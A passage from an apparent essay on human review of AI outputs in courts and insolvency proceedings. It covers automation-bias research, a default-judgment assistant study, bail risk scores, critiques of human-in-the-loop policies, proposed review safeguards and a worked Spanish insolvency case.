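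Sales also argued that courts may insist on human checks of AI judgments while getting rid of the work through which people learn to check them (Hilborne, *Sales*, 2026). He warned of the long-term danger that people "gradually lose the ability to know whether it has got the answer wrong" (Legal Cheek, *AI risks de-skilling the next generation of lawyers, warns Supreme Court justice*, 2026).

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) allows AI to support judges in England and Wales but not to replace their decisions. Judges must review, verify and approve every output they use, according to Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026). But this duty does not ensure that the review changes anything. Legal Cheek's *Public likely to accept AI-made decisions in time, says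 top judge* reports that Vos expects a judge who receives 1,000 machine decisions to end up approving them.

### Reviewers with machine advice

The most relevant recent experiment concerns default judgments, which a court issues when the defendant never answers the claim. They resemble Spanish classifications in which nobody opposes the administrator's report. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases, and staff have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements.

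Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had given judgment. About 4% had a defect that should have prevented any judgment, and in 10% the court should have reduced the amount. The court had rejected none of the 92 requests in a random sample, although six had a defect serious enough to prevent judgment. So human review can be close to a formality even when no AI is involved.

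The researchers then built an assistant on the language model GPT-4.1 and tested it with 66 law students. For each requirement, the assistant proposed "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and showed the passage it relied on. The students were split into two groups and had up to ten minutes per case. Only one group could see the assistant's proposals. The table shows how often each group was right on four of the seven requirements.

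| Requirement | Students alone | Students with the assistant | Assistant alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and claim still in time | 78% | 88% | 87% |
| Amount owed when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% |
| Debtor's last known address | 85% | 92% | 89% |
| Amount requested matches the original claim | 90% | 91% | 93% |

Across all seven requirements, the assistant raised the students' accuracy from about 88% to 94% and cut their time by about a quarter. Students who used it caught most of its mistakes but accepted a few that unaided students avoided. Changing the defendants' names to ones associated with a different race or gender made almost no difference to the assistant's own accuracy.

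This is good evidence for using AI to check whether a company filed its accounts. It is much weaker evidence for using AI to assess intent, because every requirement in the experiment could be answered from the file.

Experts may also find harsh errors harder to correct when they believe AI made them. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed education experts (more than 1,300 teachers, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*) student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either a person or AI. When the score was too harsh, the experts' revised marks were on average 22% further from the correct one under the AI label. Marking differs from judging a court case, but a mistaken proposal of "culpable" is also a harsh error that an expert is supposed to correct.

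*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four, the participants were experts doing tasks from their own field. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the answer and an incentive to click through quickly.

### When corrections do more harm than good

A reviewer can also make results worse by overruling correct proposals. Suppose a program makes 1,000 proposals and 100 are wrong. The reviewer corrects 60 of those but also overturns 5% of the 900 correct ones, which adds 45 errors. The number of errors falls only from 100 to 85. If the reviewer instead overturns 8% of the correct proposals, it rises to 112.

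Review reduces errors only if *ce* > *o*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the program's error rate, *c* is the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer corrects, and *o* is the share of correct proposals that the reviewer overturns. This condition is harder to meet when the program is more accurate. If only 20 of the 1,000 proposals are wrong, the first reviewer corrects 12 of them but overturns 49 correct ones, so the number of errors rises from 20 to 57.

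A reviewer therefore needs some way to tell the wrong proposals from the right ones, such as information the program lacks. The students had the full file, and with the assistant they were about one percentage point more accurate than the assistant alone, a difference that could be chance. A judge who hears the bank's employee gets information that was never in the ledger, which only rereading the program's summary would not provide.

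### Risk scores in bail and sentencing

American judges have had machine advice for much longer in criminal cases, where scores estimate how likely someone is to miss a court date or reoffend. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research and concludes that the scores have had modest effects at most.

In the first randomised field trial, with a sample of 1,891, judges followed the recommendations 70% of the time, but judges who saw them made about as many errors as judges who did not. There was also no significant difference by race or gender. Following a recommendation is weak evidence that a judge deferred to it, since the judge would often have reached the same decision anyway.

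Judges' reasons for departing from an algorithm's advice vary in quality. In a study of 62 judges, some outperformed the algorithm, apparently by making good use of facts it did not have, such as aggravating circumstances. Others were too ready to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was a poor predictor of misconduct. In Virginia, judges' departures from a sentencing tool were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants. Letting judges overrule a tool can therefore bring back bias that the tool was meant to reduce.

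Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign that judges rely too much on these scores. In Virginia, the tool's influence declined over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a similar result from Kentucky, where judges adjusted to a risk tool and then gradually returned to their earlier practice.

This is only limited reassurance about language models. The pretrial tools in one review scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, so judges had good reason to doubt them, but Sales is worried about tools that are nearly always right. A language model can also supply three pages of reasons, which a risk score does not, and a tired judge might adopt them.

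### Ben Green's critique

In a 2022 article, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, the American researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee these algorithms. He argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies then cause harm because an agency can defend a faulty tool by pointing to the person who is supposed to correct it, and can blame that person when errors go uncorrected.

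Green proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public would then be able to review and approve the justification before the agency adopted the tool.

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) also argues that a human in the loop is not a sufficient safeguard. A system can change what reviewers notice and how confident they feel, even if they make the final decision.

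One reply is that judges do overrule risk scores, and the law students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. Another is that the alternatives may be worse. The Los Angeles court had human reviewers and no assistant, and it still missed all six serious defects in the sample. Abolishing the duty to review would not stop agencies from buying tools, so the people affected could lose a weak protection and get nothing in return.

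These replies show that review can work for some tasks, but they do not provide the evidence Green demands about the particular task. The bail trial suggests that people can overrule a tool often without overruling it correctly. In Michigan, the state later reversed 44% of the fraud findings that had also gone to an investigator. The EU's article 14 has the weakness Green describes, because it requires suppliers to make oversight possible but does not require anyone to show that oversight catches errors. Nobody has yet produced that evidence for findings of intent, so an office that adopts a tool because "a human decides" is relying on an untested safeguard.

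### Ways to make review effective

The evidence is strongest for linking each claim to a document. The Los Angeles assistant first retrieves relevant pages and extracts quotations from them. Software then looks for each quotation in the original file and discards any it cannot find, and the model writes its explanation only after this check. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which free-form explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice, while explanations they could check against evidence reduced this effect. In another experiment they describe, with 206 law students, highlighting passages in legal complaints cut the time needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, but AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

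However, a link cannot lead the reviewer to a document that the program overlooked. D. Y. Chandrachud, a former chief justice of India, points out in Business Standard's *AI can do boring work, decisions must belong to judges* that a checker can spot a non-existent case in 30 seconds, but a casual check misses an invented paragraph in a real judgment. To catch this, the reviewer has to open the document and read the text around the quotation.

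Judges can also record a provisional view before they see the AI output. In a 2021 experiment that did not involve judges, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested related designs, including one that made people decide before seeing the advice. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice, though people disliked the most effective ones. In the JudgeGPT trial, targeted training seems to have encouraged judges to decide before asking for a draft, but the trial did not test whether this made them more accurate about intent.

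Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, sometimes has AI draft a ruling after he has decided the case, according to Minnesota Lawyer (2026). In a June 2026 lecture, Dame Victoria Sharp, a senior English judge, warned of "hidden dependencies that shape the answer before the judge has fully reasoned" their way to it, as reported in The Justice Gap's *Senior judge warns of dangers of ‘gradual drift’ towards AI justice*.

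Deciding first has a drawback, because people tend to defend a view once they have written it down. The American judge Schlegel writes in *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking* that an AI tool also tends to build an argument around whatever conclusion the prompt suggests. Judges should therefore record in their provisional note what would change their mind, and leave their conclusion out of the prompt. Writing the note also gives judges some of the practice that Sales fears they will lose.

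For intent, the tool should present evidence on both sides and give no score for guilt. The support for this is indirect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list several experiments in which an initial figure pulled judges' decisions towards it. The Los Angeles assistant helped even though it gave a one-word answer, but its users could check that answer in the file, and nobody can look up whether a director meant to cheat his creditors. Presenting both sides could also mislead if the program pads a weak case to the length of a strong one. It should be able to report that it found nothing in the director's favour and list where it looked.

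The parties should see the output and be able to answer it. No experiment seems to have tested this measure in court, but the reasoning for it is fairly strong. The director knows about the gearbox and has more reason than anyone to read the output closely. In *VP Evans v HMRC* (2025), a UK tax judge disclosed that he had used AI summaries as a first draft and checked them, so disclosure need not be burdensome. The measure does little for people who never respond, such as most of the Los Angeles defendants.

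Reviewers also need enough time. The students had more than twice as long as the court's staff and rejected more defective claims even without AI. They also had a checklist, so the comparison does not show how much the extra time helped. Still, four minutes is too short to hear an explanation. If a program halves preparation time, the office should not double the number of files.

Finally, an office can log and audit how reviewers respond. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends requiring reviewers to give reasons whether they agree or disagree, and auditing a sample of agreements. If only disagreement requires a written reason, agreeing becomes the quickest way to finish. India's draft court rules of June 2026 would add a register of AI tools and a database of incidents, and Chandrachud also wants independent audits.

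An auditor can learn little from the agreement rate alone. If a program is right in 95% of cases, a perfect reviewer agrees with 95% of its proposals, and one who approves everything agrees with 100%. Over 40 files, even the perfect reviewer has a 13% chance of finding nothing to correct (0.95 to the power of 40). Planting errors in training files and counting how many the reviewer finds is more informative. For intent, the planted errors should include a missing explanation as well as a wrong date. The logs would also help a director argue, under the *SCHUFA* ruling, that a score had in effect decided his case.

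### The building-supplies case from filing to judgment

The company files on 1 December, and the judge opens the proceedings and appoints an administrator. The administrator's program matches the ledger with the bank statements, puts the emails in date order and lists what is missing. The administrator phones the director, whose company email no longer works, and asks what the records leave out. The director mentions the bank's calls and a damaged gearbox. He also says that he phoned the builder on 12 March, after the bookkeeper's warning, and that the builder promised to pay.

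Before opening the program's analysis, the administrator writes half a page. The note says that the filing was late, probably counting from June, and that the van price looks suspicious, though a mechanic's confirmation about the gearbox would change that. The program then sets out the evidence for three possible starting dates, with a link for every item. The evidence for 1 March is the unpaid invoices and the bookkeeper's message. Because that date conflicts with the note, the administrator asks for the phone records, which show an eleven-minute call to the builder on the afternoon of 1 March.

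The program has also found that the company repaid the director 15,000 euros of his own loan the day after the wages went out, which he did not mention. The administrator asks him about the repayment and sends him the draft findings with the linked documents. His formal chance to answer comes only after the report, but mistakes are easier to correct before then. He sends back a mechanic's text message about the gearbox, and a valuer who takes it into account puts the vans at between 60,000 and 70,000 euros.

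The administrator decides to propose "culpable" and writes the reasons, relying on the late filing, the missing accounts and the van sale. The office also has a colleague examine a random sample of its "fortuitous" proposals from the start, without seeing the program's output, because those cases may have no hearing that would reveal a mistake.

The director's lawyer receives the report, the program's output and a list of the searches behind it. The judge reads the report and the director's answer, and writes down a provisional view and some questions. The judge uses the court's official tool only after that, to find every document that mentions the loan or the vans. Under the Spanish instruction, the judge must still weigh those documents. At the hearing, the bank's employee remembers telling the director in May that approval looked likely. The brother admits that nobody offered the vans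 to a dealer.

The judge finds that the director should have known of the insolvency on 1 June, when the builder collapsed, because a loan was likely but not promised. The judge also finds that he was grossly negligent about the price but not trying to hide the vans. The judge counts the repayment of the director's own loan against him when setting the disqualification. The judge writes down these findings before asking for a draft, then checks every factual sentence in the draft against the file.

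The review did not change the classification, because the filing would have been a month late even if the period had started on 1 September, and the director did not disprove fault or causation. It did reduce what he may have to pay. With 1 March as the starting date and the vans at book value, the delay and the sale could have accounted for up to 210,000 euros of the shortfall (140,000 for the delay and 70,000 for the sale). They now account for at most 110,000 euros (80,000 and 30,000). The judgment also no longer suggests that he cheated his creditors, which matters to anyone who might employ him.

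The same steps could appear in the file without anyone having thought about the case. An auditor could look for these signs:

| Stage | Sign that review has become a formality |
|---|---|
| Collecting evidence | Nobody spoke to the director, and the file treats his silence as an admission |
| Provisional view | The administrator saved the note after opening the output, or copied its wording |
| Administrator's report | The report relies on 40 linked documents, and the administrator opened three |
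| Proposal of "fortuitous" | Nobody ever re-examines such files without the program |
| Director's answer | He received the conclusions but not the documents or the list of searches |
| Hearing | The judge asked only questions that the program had suggested |
| Judgment | A draft that found fault existed before the hearing, or the final text never mentions the wages |

None of these signs proves that a finding is wrong. A judge who prints the documents and reads them at home leaves no trace in the log, and copied wording may be accurate. But if several signs appear in one file, another person should go through it without the AI output and phone the director. That might take a day or two, which is short compared with a disqualification of at least two years.
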